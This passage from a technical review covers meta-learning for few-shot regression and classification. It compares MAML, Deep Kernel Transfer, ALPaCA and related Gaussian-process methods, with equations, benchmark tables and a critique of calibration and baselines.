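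First-order MAML ignores all second derivatives. Finn and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in a 5-way 1-shot test and ran about a third faster. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) proved that full MAML can guarantee an arbitrarily small gradient but first-order MAML cannot. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such limits on convergence motivated later variants, including Hessian-free and implicit MAML. Instability remains a problem in practice, and *MAML-en-LLM* (2024), which applies MAML to language models, lists spiky losses and extreme sensitivity to the learning rate among its limitations.

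### MAML as a hierarchical Bayesian model

Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that MAML approximates inference in a hierarchical model. Each task has its own weights $\mathbf{w}_t$, drawn from a prior that depends on the shared weights $\mathbf{w}$. Empirical Bayes would choose $\mathbf{w}$ to maximise the marginal likelihood of the data $\mathcal{D}_t$ from all the tasks:

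$$\prod_t \int p(\mathcal{D}_t\mid\mathbf{w}_t)\,p(\mathbf{w}_t\mid\mathbf{w})\,d\mathbf{w}_t.$$

This integral has no closed form for a neural network. MAML approximates it using a single value of $\mathbf{w}_t$, the one at the end of the inner loop.

The inner loop has no explicit prior, but stopping after a few steps acts like one because it keeps the adapted weights near their starting point $\mathbf{w}$. For linear regression, a fixed number of gradient steps gives exactly the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on $\mathbf{w}$. The prior's covariance depends on the inputs, the step size and the number of steps.

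In a model with one weight, where the support loss is a negative log likelihood with curvature 1 and the step size is 0.1, one step moves the weight 10% of the way to the value that best fits the support set. A prior with variance 0.11 would have the same effect. Five steps move the weight 41% of the way, as a prior with variance 0.69 would. Taking more steps is therefore like using a vaguer prior. In a nonlinear network, the end point need not be the most probable value under any simple prior.

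Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a single value of a task's weights is a poor substitute for integrating over them unless the data determine them sharply. In the sine-wave experiments of Finn and colleagues, each task had five to twenty data points for a network with nearly 1,800 weights. By MacKay's standard, one should integrate over weights that are so poorly determined.

Grant and colleagues' remedy, LLAMA, places a Gaussian around the adapted weights using a Laplace approximation. It produced sensibly varied sine waves when the data were ambiguous. But it keeps the inner loop and needs a further approximation to the second derivatives. On an image task, it increased training time from five hours to nine.

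### Deep Kernel Transfer

Patacchiola and colleagues avoid the approximation by choosing a model whose integral has a closed form. They call their method Deep Kernel Transfer (DKT). Let $\rho_t$ be everything specific to task $t$, while the base-kernel parameters $\theta$ and the network weights $\mathbf{w}$ are common to all tasks. If task $t$ has inputs $X_t$ and targets $\mathbf{y}_t$, its marginal likelihood is

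$$p(\mathbf{y}_t\mid X_t,\theta,\mathbf{w}) = \int p(\mathbf{y}_t\mid X_t,\rho_t,\theta,\mathbf{w})\,p(\rho_t\mid\theta)\,d\rho_t.$$

With a linear base kernel, $\rho_t$ is the task's own vector of last-layer weights, and integrating over it gives a GP with a linear deep kernel, as before. With other base kernels, $\rho_t$ is the whole function $f_t$. In both cases $\mathbf{y}_t$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $C_t$, the deep kernel's matrix for the task's inputs plus the noise. Given the shared parameters, the tasks are independent, so their likelihoods multiply and the logarithms add:

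$$\log p = \sum_t\Big(-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}_t^\top C_t^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t - \tfrac12\log\lvert C_t\rvert\Big) + \text{constant}.$$

No task-specific parameters remain, so there is nothing for an inner loop to optimise. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random task and pool its support and query examples, with their targets.
2. Run the inputs through the shared network and fill in $C_t$.
3. Compute the task's log marginal likelihood.
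4. Take one gradient step on the network weights and the base-kernel parameters.

At test time, both sets of parameters stay fixed:

1. Compute the features of the new task's support and query inputs.
2. Put the support examples into the usual GP formulas to get a mean and variance for each query input.

Training uses the same gradients as ordinary DKL and doesn't differentiate through gradient steps. With ten examples per task, $C_t$ is a 10 × 10 matrix, so exact inference is fast even though its running time grows cubically with the number of examples. Because the support and query sets are pooled, training doesn't require a particular split between them. By the chain rule, the marginal likelihood of ten targets includes predictions conditioned on zero through nine other targets. MAML's objective is computed only on the query set after learning from the support set, so it is closer to the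 conditional marginal likelihood.

*Bayesian Meta-Learning Through Variational Gaussian Processes* (2021) describes fitting the GP's mean and kernel as meta-training, and conditioning on the support set as adaptation. *Meta-Learning Theory-Informed Inductive Biases using Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes* (2025) uses this approach, training a deep kernel on synthetic tasks from a theoretical model of efficient coding and then applying the kernel to biological data.

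*Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression* (Harrison, Sharma and Pavone, 2018) used a closed-form inner loop before DKT did. Its method, ALPaCA, applies Bayesian linear regression to the last layer of a shared network. It learns the mean and covariance of the last-layer weights from earlier tasks, which makes it a GP with a learned mean and a learned linear kernel. DKT extends the idea to any base kernel and trains on the full marginal likelihood, whereas ALPaCA trains on predictions of later points from a random number of earlier ones.

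Both methods keep the network fixed at test time, while MAML adapts all its weights to the new task. Harrison and colleagues accept that a fixed network gives ALPaCA less capacity than MAML, but they found that ALPaCA's predictions improved more steadily as data arrived.

### Separate functions, one kernel

DKT gives each task its own function, whereas a single deep-kernel GP fitted to the data from all the tasks would use one function for all of them. Suppose two tasks are to learn $\sin x$ and $-\sin x$, and both have an observation at $x = \pi/2$, with targets 1 and −1. Under a single GP with signal variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, these are two measurements of the same function value, and their log marginal likelihood is −99.9. The GP could only fit them with a higher noise variance, and it would predict 0 at that input for both tasks. Under DKT with the same variances, the covariance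 between the two targets is zero and the log marginal likelihood is −2.8.

At the other extreme, one could train a new deep kernel on each support set. This keeps the tasks separate, but all the network's weights must then be learned from five points. DKT shares one kernel across tasks, so many tasks can help determine it, but keeps a separate function for each task.

### Why many tasks might make type-II maximum likelihood safe

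DKT still picks single values for the network weights by maximising a marginal likelihood, the procedure that led to overfitting in ordinary DKL. Patacchiola and colleagues expect the pooled data from all tasks to determine these weights "without underfitting or overfitting".

The earlier example with four inputs shows how extra tasks can help. The targets were 0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −0.5, and a network could make them fall on a straight line by sorting the features by target. Suppose a second task has targets 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 at the same inputs. The features that sort the first task's targets leave the second task's out of order. The table gives the training objective $J$ on these features, with the best shared signal variance (lower is better).

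| Correlation between neighbours | First task alone | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 0.61 | −0.37 | 4.85 |
| 0.88 | −1.31 | 13.14 |

Raising the correlations improves the training objective when there is one task but makes it much worse when there are two. The second task does not give complete protection, because a network with two output features could use one for each task, and both sets of targets would again lie on straight lines. The argument therefore holds only when there are many more tasks than the network can encode in this way.

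The sine-wave experiments meet that condition easily. The network had fewer than 2,000 weights and trained for 500,000 steps, each on one task of ten points. The argument is weaker for the face experiments, which had only 32 people to train on. Another reviewer warned that a powerful network could almost solve the tasks by itself, which would leave the GP with a very simple problem and poorly calibrated uncertainty.

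### Periodic functions

Patacchiola and colleagues used the sine-wave tasks from the paper by Finn and colleagues that introduced MAML. Each task is a wave with an amplitude between 0.1 and 5, a phase between 0 and $\pi$, and noise of standard deviation 0.1. Training tasks have five support and five query points, with inputs between −5 and 5. Test tasks have five support and 200 query points. An "out-of-range" version extends the test inputs to 10, beyond the training range.

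The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over three runs. Feature transfer trains one network on all the tasks and then fine-tunes it on each support set. "No transfer" trains a new deep kernel on each support set.

| Method | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Feature transfer, 1 step | 2.94 | 6.13 |
| Feature transfer, 100 steps | 2.67 | 6.94 |
| MAML, 1 step | 2.76 | 8.45 |
| ALPaCA | 0.14 | 5.92 |
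| No transfer, RBF kernel | 2.85 | 3.65 |
| No transfer, spectral mixture kernel | 2.08 | 4.11 |
| DKT, RBF kernel | 1.38 | 2.61 |
| DKT, spectral mixture kernel | 0.08 | 0.10 |

DKT with a spectral mixture kernel has the lowest error in range and by far the lowest out of range. *Adaptive Deep Kernel Learning* (2019), which adapts the kernel to each task, reported an in-range error of 0.14 on a similar problem.

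If amplitudes and phases are uniformly distributed, the average of all the sine waves is the curve $1.62\cos x$. Predicting this curve for every task, without looking at the support set, gives an error of about 3.0 in range and 2.9 out of range. MAML's in-range error of 2.76 is only slightly lower, so MAML had learned very little from the five support points.

This is hard to reconcile with the original MAML experiments, in which Finn and colleagues found that MAML adapted quickly from five points, ended with a much lower loss than fine-tuning, and kept improving with further gradient steps. The DKT comparison allowed MAML only one step, and it did no better than feature transfer with 100 steps. A weak MAML baseline probably explains part of the large gap between DKT and MAML. ALPaCA is a stronger comparison for the in-range test. Harrison and colleagues also found that ALPaCA beat MAML on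 sine waves for every number of support points, especially when there were few.

### How much the periodic kernel contributes

Replacing the RBF kernel with the spectral mixture kernel reduces the in-range error from 2.85 to 2.08 without transfer, and from 1.38 to 0.08 with transfer. This periodic kernel is therefore of little use until other tasks have helped to set its parameters, since five noisy points are rarely enough to determine a wave's period.

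A periodic kernel is not necessary for good in-range predictions, however. Every wave in this family has the form

$$A\sin(x+\varphi) = a\sin x + b\cos x,$$

so a network that learns these two features leaves only two unknowns for each task. A linear base kernel can then fit the function from five points. Sendera, Tabor and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Gaussian Processes for Few-Shot Regression*, whose authors include Patacchiola, repeated the DKT experiment with three base kernels:

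| DKT base kernel | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| RBF | 1.36 | 2.94 |
| Spectral mixture | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Linear | 0.02 | 6.61 |

In range, the linear kernel matched the spectral mixture kernel. ALPaCA, which is also a GP with a learned linear kernel, fits this pattern with an error of 0.14. Good in-range predictions therefore come from shared features and exact inference for each task, provided the base kernel suits the features. The RBF kernel suits them less well, probably because five points are too few to narrow down the much wider range of functions it allows.

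Outside the training range, the advantage depends almost entirely on the periodic kernel. The network used by Patacchiola and colleagues has ReLU units, so its output is piecewise linear and eventually continues in a straight line beyond the training data. A linear kernel on these features also predicts a straight line there. A cosine applied to the same features keeps oscillating, as a sine wave does.

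The linear kernel's error bars were also poor out of range, with an average negative log likelihood of 38.38, compared with −0.70 for the spectral mixture kernel. The linear kernel's squared error also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31.63.

Patacchiola and colleagues concluded that their method with an appropriate kernel works better than adapting the kernel to each task. For these sine waves, choosing an appropriate kernel meant already expecting the functions to repeat beyond the observed range. Sendera and colleagues warn that such an expectation can be harmful if new tasks do not follow the pattern of the training tasks, for example if the training functions are periodic and the test functions are not.

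### Head pose and object pose

The other regression test in the DKT paper uses 133 greyscale photographs of each of 37 people, taken from different angles, with 32 people for training and five for testing. Each task is a sequence of views of a face, and the model predicts the head's tilt. In the out-of-range version, training uses only the ten leftmost angles, while testing uses all angles. The linear-kernel results come from Sendera and colleagues and the rest from Patacchiola and colleagues.

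| Method | In range | Out of range |
|---|---|---|
| Feature transfer, 100 steps | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| MAML, 1 step | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| DKT, RBF kernel | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| DKT, spectral mixture kernel | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| DKT, linear kernel | 0.04 | 0.12 |

Here DKT roughly halved MAML's in-range error, and the gain did not depend on periodicity. The linear kernel did best, and the spectral mixture kernel beat the RBF kernel by less than the variation between runs. This is better evidence for DKT itself than the sine-wave results, but the test was small, with five test people, and MAML took only a single gradient step. The out-of-range version was not clearly harder, since both baselines had lower errors there than in range.

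Sendera and colleagues added a test for memorisation during training. Each task is to predict the orientation of one object from images of it, with 15 support and 15 query images. Only 50 objects are available for training, so a network can memorise each object's reference position and ignore the support set, but it then fails on new objects. MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39, and a version regularised against memorisation had 2.26. DKT had 1.82 with an RBF kernel and 1.79 with a spectral mixture kernel, without special regularisation. The MAML figures come from an earlier paper rather than a new run, but the difference is large and again does not depend on a periodic kernel.

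### A face with most of the image covered

Patacchiola and colleagues tested the error bars by covering 95% of one image in a head-pose sequence. DKT predicted a tilt close to the true value and gave it a large variance. Feature transfer predicted an unrealistic pose, with no indication that the prediction was unreliable.

This result is desirable, but it is only one plotted example. The wide error bar depends on the network giving the covered image features that differ from those of the support images, and DKT's training doesn't require this. The accurate prediction is even weaker evidence, because a GP's mean returns to a default value for unfamiliar features, and that value may be close to the true tilt by chance. Two reviewers asked for a quantitative test of the uncertainty. The published paper added calibration figures for classification but none for regression.

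## Whether few-shot classification loses accuracy or calibration

Patacchiola and colleagues concluded that a simple Bayesian model can replace complex meta-learning routines "without loss of accuracy". Most few-shot research at the time was on classification. With class labels, the integral that DKT uses for regression no longer has a closed form. Sampling or a variational approximation could estimate it, but either would have to run again for every new task, which would bring back an inner loop.

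### Label regression

DKT avoids the problem by treating classification as regression, an old technique known as label regression or least-squares classification. It uses five GPs for a 5-way task, one per class. The GP for class $c$ has a target of +1 for each image of that class and −1 for every other image. The task's log marginal likelihood is the sum of the five GPs' log marginal likelihoods, which have the same closed form as before and share one covariance matrix. To classify a query image, DKT computes the five predictive means, passes each through a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) and picks the class with the highest value.

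The GP's variance depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for all five classes, and DKT does not use it in the class probabilities. Those probabilities depend heavily on how one converts the GP's means into them. Suppose the fit is perfect, with a mean of 1 for the right class and −1 for the other four. Dividing the five sigmoid values by their sum gives the right class a probability of 0.40. A softmax on the means gives 0.65, and the Gaussian likelihood with noise variance 1, normalised over the classes, gives 0.93. All three methods choose the same class, so label regression can be accurate even though its confidence is almost arbitrary before calibration.

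### Accuracy with a small network

Patacchiola and colleagues used the standard datasets CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and mini-ImageNet, which has 600 photographs of each of 100 everyday classes. They trained every method from scratch with the same four-layer network and tested it on 3,000 random 5-way tasks with unseen classes, where guessing would give 20% accuracy.

The simplest competing method, feature transfer, trains an ordinary classifier and then fits a new last layer to each support set. Baseline++ does the same with a last layer based on cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two feature vectors. Prototypical networks average the features of each class's support images and pick the class with the nearest average. Matching networks take a weighted vote among the support images, and relation networks learn a second network that scores how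 similar two images are. SimpleShot uses a nearest-neighbour method on normalised features, and its figures come from its own paper. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | CUB, 1-shot | CUB, 5-shot | mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | mini-ImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature transfer | 46.19 | 68.40 | 39.51 | 60.51 |
| Baseline++ | 61.75 | 78.51 | 47.15 | 66.18 |
| SimpleShot | – | – | 49.69 | 66.92 |
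| Matching networks | 60.19 | 75.11 | 48.25 | 62.71 |
| Prototypical networks | 52.52 | 75.93 | 44.19 | 64.07 |
| Relation networks | 62.52 | 78.22 | 48.76 | 64.20 |
| MAML (first-order) | 56.11 | 74.84 | 45.39 | 61.58 |
| DKT, cosine kernel | 63.37 | 77.73 | 48.64 | 62.85 |
| DKT, centred cosine kernel | 62.96 | 77.76 | 49.73 | 64.00 |

With one example per class, DKT had the highest accuracy on both datasets. Its lead on CUB was 0.85 points, more than the variation between runs. On mini-ImageNet it led SimpleShot by 0.04 points, well within that variation. The two top scores came from different kernels. The plain cosine kernel, which was best on CUB, trailed both SimpleShot and relation networks on mini-ImageNet.

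With five examples per class on mini-ImageNet, DKT with a cosine kernel was 3.3 percentage points less accurate than Baseline++ and 4.1 points less accurate than SimpleShot. Centring the features raised its accuracy by only about one point.

MAML is the clearest example of the complex routines that DKT is meant to replace. DKT beat it in all four columns, by 1.3 to 7.3 points, so on this evidence replacing MAML with a GP loses no accuracy. But Baseline++ also beat MAML in all four columns, without a GP or any meta-learning, so MAML was not hard to beat.

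The choice of similarity measure explains much of the variation. On CUB with one example, switching from feature transfer to Baseline++ raised accuracy by 15.6 points. On the same test, DKT scored 63.37% with a cosine kernel, 60.23% with a linear kernel and 55.34% with an RBF kernel. The RBF result is slightly worse than MAML's, so replacing MAML with DKT would not have improved accuracy on this test with RBF, the most common GP kernel.

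### New domains and larger networks

DKT did better when the test images came from a different collection from the training images. One experiment trained the methods on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and tested them on letters and digits from EMNIST. The other trained them on mini-ImageNet and tested them on the bird images in CUB.

| Method | Omniglot to EMNIST, 1-shot | Omniglot to EMNIST, 5-shot | mini-ImageNet to CUB, 1-shot | mini-ImageNet to CUB, 5-shot |
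|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 56.84 | 80.01 | 39.19 | 57.31 |
| Prototypical networks | 72.04 | 87.22 | 33.27 | 52.16 |
| Relation networks | 75.62 | 87.84 | 37.13 | 51.76 |
| MAML (first-order) | 72.68 | 83.54 | 34.01 | 48.83 |
| DKT, linear kernel | 75.97 | 89.51 | 38.72 | 54.20 |
| DKT, centred cosine kernel | 75.40 | 90.30 | 40.14 | 56.40 |

With the centred cosine kernel, DKT was first or within a point of the best competitor on all four tests. No competitor was as consistent. Baseline++, for example, did well on birds but had the worst results on characters. DKT's consistency is better evidence for the method than its narrow 1-shot wins within one dataset, although accuracy on birds was low for every method. With one example per class, DKT reached 40% on birds after training on everyday objects, compared with 63% after training on other birds.

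Patacchiola and colleagues excluded published methods that used deeper networks or more elaborate training schedules, so that they could compare the algorithms fairly. This leaves open how DKT would have ranked against the best systems of 2020. Their one test with a larger network, a ten-layer ResNet on CUB, suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less as networks improve. With one example, DKT rose to 72.27% and MAML to 70.32%, which cut DKT's lead over MAML from about seven points to two. Prototypical networks, which had been about ten points behind DKT on the small network, passed it with 73.22%. With five examples, DKT was first with 85.64%, but Baseline++ and prototypical networks were within 0.7 points.

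### Calibration before and after rescaling

In the DKT paper, Patacchiola and colleagues tested calibration on CUB by fitting a temperature to each method on 3,000 tasks and then measuring the expected calibration error on 3,000 others. DKT's error was 0.026 with one example per class and 0.012 with five. Both values are low, but prototypical networks, which involve no Bayesian inference, had lower errors of 0.011 and 0.009.

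Snell and Zemel (2020), in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes*, reran most of these methods with the same code but describe no temperature step. Their errors were much larger. Ke, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Logistic-softmax Likelihood in Bayesian Meta-learning for Few-shot Classification*, list them for 5-shot tasks:

| Method | CUB | mini-ImageNet | mini-ImageNet to CUB |
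|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 0.421 | 0.395 | 0.315 |
| Relation networks | 0.438 | 0.330 | 0.234 |
| Prototypical networks | 0.034 | 0.035 | 0.009 |
| DKT, cosine kernel | 0.187 | 0.287 | 0.236 |

DKT's CUB entry may be a copying error, because its average and maximum calibration errors are both identical to feature transfer's. The other two columns are enough to show that DKT's unscaled probabilities were unreliable.

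Temperature scaling probably accounts for most of the disagreement between the two papers. On 5-shot CUB tasks, it reduced the ECE of relation networks from 0.438 to 0.028 and that of Baseline++ from 0.421 to 0.020. DKT's low ECE is therefore weak evidence that the GP improves calibration, because the same correction gave these two methods, which have no GP, an ECE almost as low. The correction also needs labelled tasks that resemble the new ones.

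Snell and Zemel suggest that calibration is poor because a Gaussian likelihood is ill-suited to discrete labels. They point out that relation networks, which also train on squared error, have the same problem. But another of their results counts against this explanation. In a small test on two measurements of iris flowers, with a fixed RBF kernel, the Gaussian likelihood had the lowest ECE of three likelihoods for up to 15 examples per class. In that test, they converted the means to probabilities with the normalised Gaussian likelihood instead of DKT's sigmoids.

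The training objective affects calibration too. Snell and Zemel also tested a GP with the logistic-softmax, a likelihood made for discrete labels. Its ECE on mini-ImageNet was 0.277 when trained on the marginal likelihood, about as bad as DKT's, but 0.026 when trained to predict the query labels from the support set.

### The one-vs-each likelihood

Snell and Zemel's own method replaces label regression with a likelihood close to the softmax. Let $f_i$ be the function value for class $i$ and $\sigma$ the sigmoid. The softmax probability of class $i$ depends only on differences between function values, and a product of pairwise comparisons bounds it from below:

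$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\ne i}e^{-(f_i-f_j)}}\;\ge\;\prod_{j\ne i}\sigma(f_i-f_j).$$

The product on the right is the one-vs-each likelihood. If the correct class has value 2 and the other four have value 0, the softmax gives 0.65 and the product gives 0.60. Normalising the product over the five classes raises it to 0.91. Snell and Zemel also noticed this tendency towards high confidence, and suggest that it arises because the product treats each comparison as independent evidence, although all four involve the same $f_i$.

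The product is convenient because each sigmoid becomes Gaussian with the help of an extra random variable. For a difference $\psi = f_i - f_j$,

$$\sigma(\psi)=\tfrac12\,e^{\psi/2}\int_0^\infty e^{-\omega\psi^2/2}\,p(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $\omega$ has a Pólya-Gamma distribution, a distribution over positive numbers designed for this identity. For a known $\omega$, the expression inside the integral has the shape of a Gaussian in $\psi$. The comparison then acts like a noisy measurement of $\psi$ with value $1/(2\omega)$ and variance $1/\omega$, and the usual GP formulas apply.

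Since $\omega$ is unknown, the method samples it. For each task it runs a Gibbs sampler, which draws each group of unknowns in turn given the others:

1. Draw initial function values from the GP prior.
2. For each labelled image, compute the difference between the value for its own class and the value for every other class.
3. Draw an $\omega$ for each difference from a Pólya-Gamma distribution that depends on that difference.
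4. Draw new function values from the Gaussian given by these measurements, and return to the second step.

If a difference is 0, the average $\omega$ is 0.25, which corresponds to a measurement of 2 with variance 4. If the difference is 4, the average $\omega$ is 0.12, and the variance doubles to about 8. Comparisons that the model already gets right therefore have less influence. Label regression lacks this adjustment, so it penalises a function value of 3 for the right class as much as a value of −1.

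Snell and Zemel ran 20 samplers in parallel, for one round per training step and 50 per test task. They trained one version on the marginal likelihood of each whole task and another on the predictive likelihood, the probability of the query labels given the support set. The table compares both versions with DKT, and all three use cosine kernels.

| Test | DKT | One-vs-each, marginal likelihood | One-vs-each, predictive likelihood |
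|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 1-shot | 63.37 | 63.98 | 60.11 |
| CUB, 5-shot | 77.73 | 77.44 | 79.07 |
| mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | 48.64 | 50.02 | 48.00 |
| mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | 62.85 | 64.58 | 67.14 |
| Omniglot to EMNIST, 1-shot | 73.06 | 68.43 | 77.00 |
| Omniglot to EMNIST, 5-shot | 88.10 | 86.22 | 87.52 |
| mini-ImageNet to CUB, 1-shot | 40.22 | 39.66 | 37.49 |
| mini-ImageNet to CUB, 5-shot | 55.65 | 55.71 | 57.23 |

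Snell and Zemel report that their method beat all its competitors on five of eight tests, but this count uses the better of its two versions on each test. Neither version beat DKT on every test. The predictive likelihood version was the better of the two on all four 5-shot tests and closed DKT's gap to Baseline++ on mini-ImageNet. The marginal likelihood version was better on the 1-shot tests, except on handwritten characters.

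The gain in calibration was larger and more consistent. Without temperature scaling, the predictive version had an ECE of 0.005 on CUB, 0.008 on mini-ImageNet and 0.020 when trained on mini-ImageNet and tested on CUB. The marginal version's ECEs were 0.026, 0.026 and 0.049.

Snell and Zemel also added heavy noise to all the images in a task. On mini-ImageNet with five examples per class, accuracy fell to 33.3% for the predictive version, 30.0% for prototypical networks and 27.8% for DKT. Their Brier scores, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, were 0.760, 0.781 and 0.792. Giving every class a probability of 0.2 would score 0.8, so the predictions of all three were almost uninformative, but their confidence was low. A Bayesian version of MAML scored 0.963, much worse than equal probabilities, because its predictions remained confident when they were little better than chance.

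In a last test, half the query images came from classes missing from the support set. The one-vs-each models were generally best at detecting these images. The detection score was the largest function value, not the variance, so the test does not show whether the GP's error bars are useful.

### The revised logistic-softmax

Ke and colleagues returned to the logistic-softmax and gave it a temperature $\tau$:

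$$p(y=k\mid\mathbf f)=\frac{\sigma(f_k/\tau)}{\sum_c \sigma(f_c/\tau)}.$$

Without the temperature ($\tau=1$), this likelihood is underconfident because a sigmoid cannot exceed 1. Function values of 1 for the right class and −1 for the other four give the right class a probability of only 0.40, compared with 0.97 at $\tau=0.2$. At $\tau=1$ the formula amounts to dividing DKT's sigmoid outputs by their sum, which may be why the two methods had such similar calibration errors on mini-ImageNet.

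The logistic-softmax also depends on the overall level of the function values. If the right class has value 5 and the others 0, the logistic-softmax at $\tau = 1$ gives 0.33, whereas the softmax gives 0.97. Subtracting 5 from every value leaves the softmax unchanged but raises the logistic-softmax to 0.95. Ke and colleagues proved that the logistic-softmax approaches the softmax as the values shift downwards. They applied this by training with a prior mean of zero and switching to −5 at test time, which added 0.5 to 1 point of accuracy. The model therefore makes its predictions under a different prior from the one used in training.

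They used a mean-field approximation instead of sampling. It treats groups of unknowns as independent and updates each group's distribution by a formula. Two rounds of updates per task were enough. When they trained on the ELBO, lowering the temperature improved accuracy by about three to five points on every test. On CUB, their model reached 65.21% with one example and 79.10% with five, compared with 63.37% and 77.73% for DKT. On mini-ImageNet with one example, it reached 47.54%, about a point below DKT.

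Its ECE was also very low, at 0.005 on CUB and 0.009 on mini-ImageNet. But Ke and colleagues tuned a temperature on validation tasks before measuring their own model's ECE, while the ECEs they copied from Snell and Zemel for the other methods were without temperature scaling. DKT's ECE on CUB after temperature scaling was 0.012, which is a fairer comparison, and the difference is small.

Both alternatives bring back the inner computation that DKT had removed. For each task, Snell and Zemel's sampler repeats a calculation that DKT does once. Ke and colleagues need only two rounds of updates, but they found that training works properly only if the outer gradient passes through those rounds, as it does in MAML. Their inner loop is much lighter than MAML's because it updates a distribution over a few dozen function values and leaves the network unchanged. For classification, then, the claim about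 simplicity depends on label regression, whose probabilities need a separate calibration step before anyone can rely on them.

### Few-shot classification with pretrained models

Tests with four-layer networks are now mainly of historical interest. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Deep Few-Shot Meta Learning* (2023) reported that starting from a pretrained feature extractor significantly improves few-shot accuracy. Much recent work starts from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without labelled examples (zero-shot classification) by comparing the photograph's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Researchers then use the few labelled images to improve that prediction, usually for all of a dataset's classes instead of five at a time.

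Miao, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Exploration of Pre-trained Models for Low-shot Image Classification*, put a GP on the frozen features of three pretrained networks, one of them CLIP's. They kept label regression but replaced the zero prior mean with CLIP's zero-shot prediction $m(x)$. If $\mathbf m$ holds these predictions for the labelled images, the GP's mean for a new image is

$$\bar f_* = m(x_*)+\mathbf{k}_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{m}).$$

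The labelled images are now needed only to correct CLIP's errors. For a photograph unlike any of them, the prediction stays at CLIP's answer. With a zero mean, it would return to zero, and accuracy was poor. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Method | 1-shot | 4-shot | 16-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 22.17 | 41.20 | 56.13 |
| CALIP-FS, a method using CLIP alone | 61.35 | 63.13 | 65.81 |
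| Linear classifiers on three networks, plus zero-shot CLIP | 61.77 | 65.89 | 69.83 |
| GP on three networks, with CLIP as the mean | 63.07 | 67.50 | 70.77 |

The GP beat the best other ensemble of the same networks by 0.9 to 1.7 points, depending on the number of examples. Most of its five-point lead over CALIP-FS at 16 examples comes from the extra networks.

A GP head also helps modestly with uncertainty. Its variance separated ImageNet photographs from sketches of the same classes with an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.825 for the best of the other ensembles. Its ECE of 0.079 was slightly worse than one competitor's, but it was best on a related measure, thresholded adaptive calibration error. Miao and colleagues kept the deep kernel from DKL but not its usual training. They did not train the networks through the GP, and they tuned the few remaining parameters on held-out images instead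 of using the marginal likelihood, except when there was one example per class.

*ProKeR* (Bendou, Ouasfi and colleagues, 2025) adapts CLIP with kernel ridge regression, a non-probabilistic method whose prediction has the same form as the GP mean above. Averaged over 11 datasets and 1 to 16 examples per class, its accuracy was 69.07% without gradient training, compared with 68.92% for the best existing method that uses such training. On ImageNet with 16 examples per class, ProKeR took 4.7 seconds, while trained methods took from three minutes to 17 hours. This is the nearest recent counterpart to DKT's claim, because a closed-form solution again replaced an optimisation loop without loss of accuracy. Training was still useful, as combining the two methods raised the average to 70.73%. Bendou and colleagues computed no variances or calibration errors, so their results support the kernel but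 not the uncertainty estimates.

Their kernel comparison gives the opposite result to the one for DKT on birds. With 16 examples per class, the RBF kernel reached 76.75% and the linear kernel 72.34%. The linear kernel is the same as cosine similarity here because CLIP's features are normalised. Snell and Zemel had suggested that linear and cosine kernels do well because they encourage the network to learn features that a straight boundary can separate. A frozen network can't adapt its features this way, which would explain why the more flexible kernel does better here.

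The pretrained network also matters more than the method on top of it. Replacing CLIP's ResNet-50 with a larger image network, ViT-B/16, raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 60.33% to 68.73%. Keeping ResNet-50 and using ProKeR with 16 labelled images per class raised accuracy only to 64.45%. On the larger network, the same labelled images added 4.5 points.

*GATE* (2026) uses no labelled examples. It represents each class by a Gaussian fitted to the features of several text descriptions, and uses Gaussian evidence to correct a frozen model's zero-shot scores at test time. It fits no GP to a support set, so it does not test whether a GP head helps when a few labels are available.

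## Kernels that adapt to each task

Deep Kernel Transfer (DKT) uses the same network, length-scale, signal variance and noise variance for every task. In *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction*, Chen, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato argue that real tasks rarely have so much in common. In drug discovery, one laboratory test may report concentrations from 1 to 20 micromolar, while another reports percentages from 0 to 100. Some tests are much noisier than others, and similar molecules behave less alike in some tests than in others.

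Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in half the tasks and 1 in the other half. If the data determine the functions well, the best single value for all tasks is about 0.71. Error bars for new measurements are then seven times too wide in the precise tasks and 29% too narrow in the noisy ones. Chen and colleagues call this underfitting. But fitting a whole deep kernel to each support set overfits, as ordinary DKL does on small datasets. The methods below share some parts of the kernel and adapt others.

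### Computing a kernel from the support set

*Adaptive Deep Kernel Learning* (ADKL), by Tossou and colleagues, adds a second network called a task encoder. It turns each support example, input and target together, into a vector. It then takes the mean and standard deviation of these vectors and passes them through a further network to get a task vector $\mathbf{z}_t$. The feature extractor receives this vector along with each input, so the kernel for task $t$ is

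$$k_t(x,x') = k\big(g(x,\mathbf{z}_t,\mathbf{w}),\,g(x',\mathbf{z}_t,\mathbf{w})\big).$$

All the weights are shared. Adapting to a new task takes one pass through the encoder and no optimisation.

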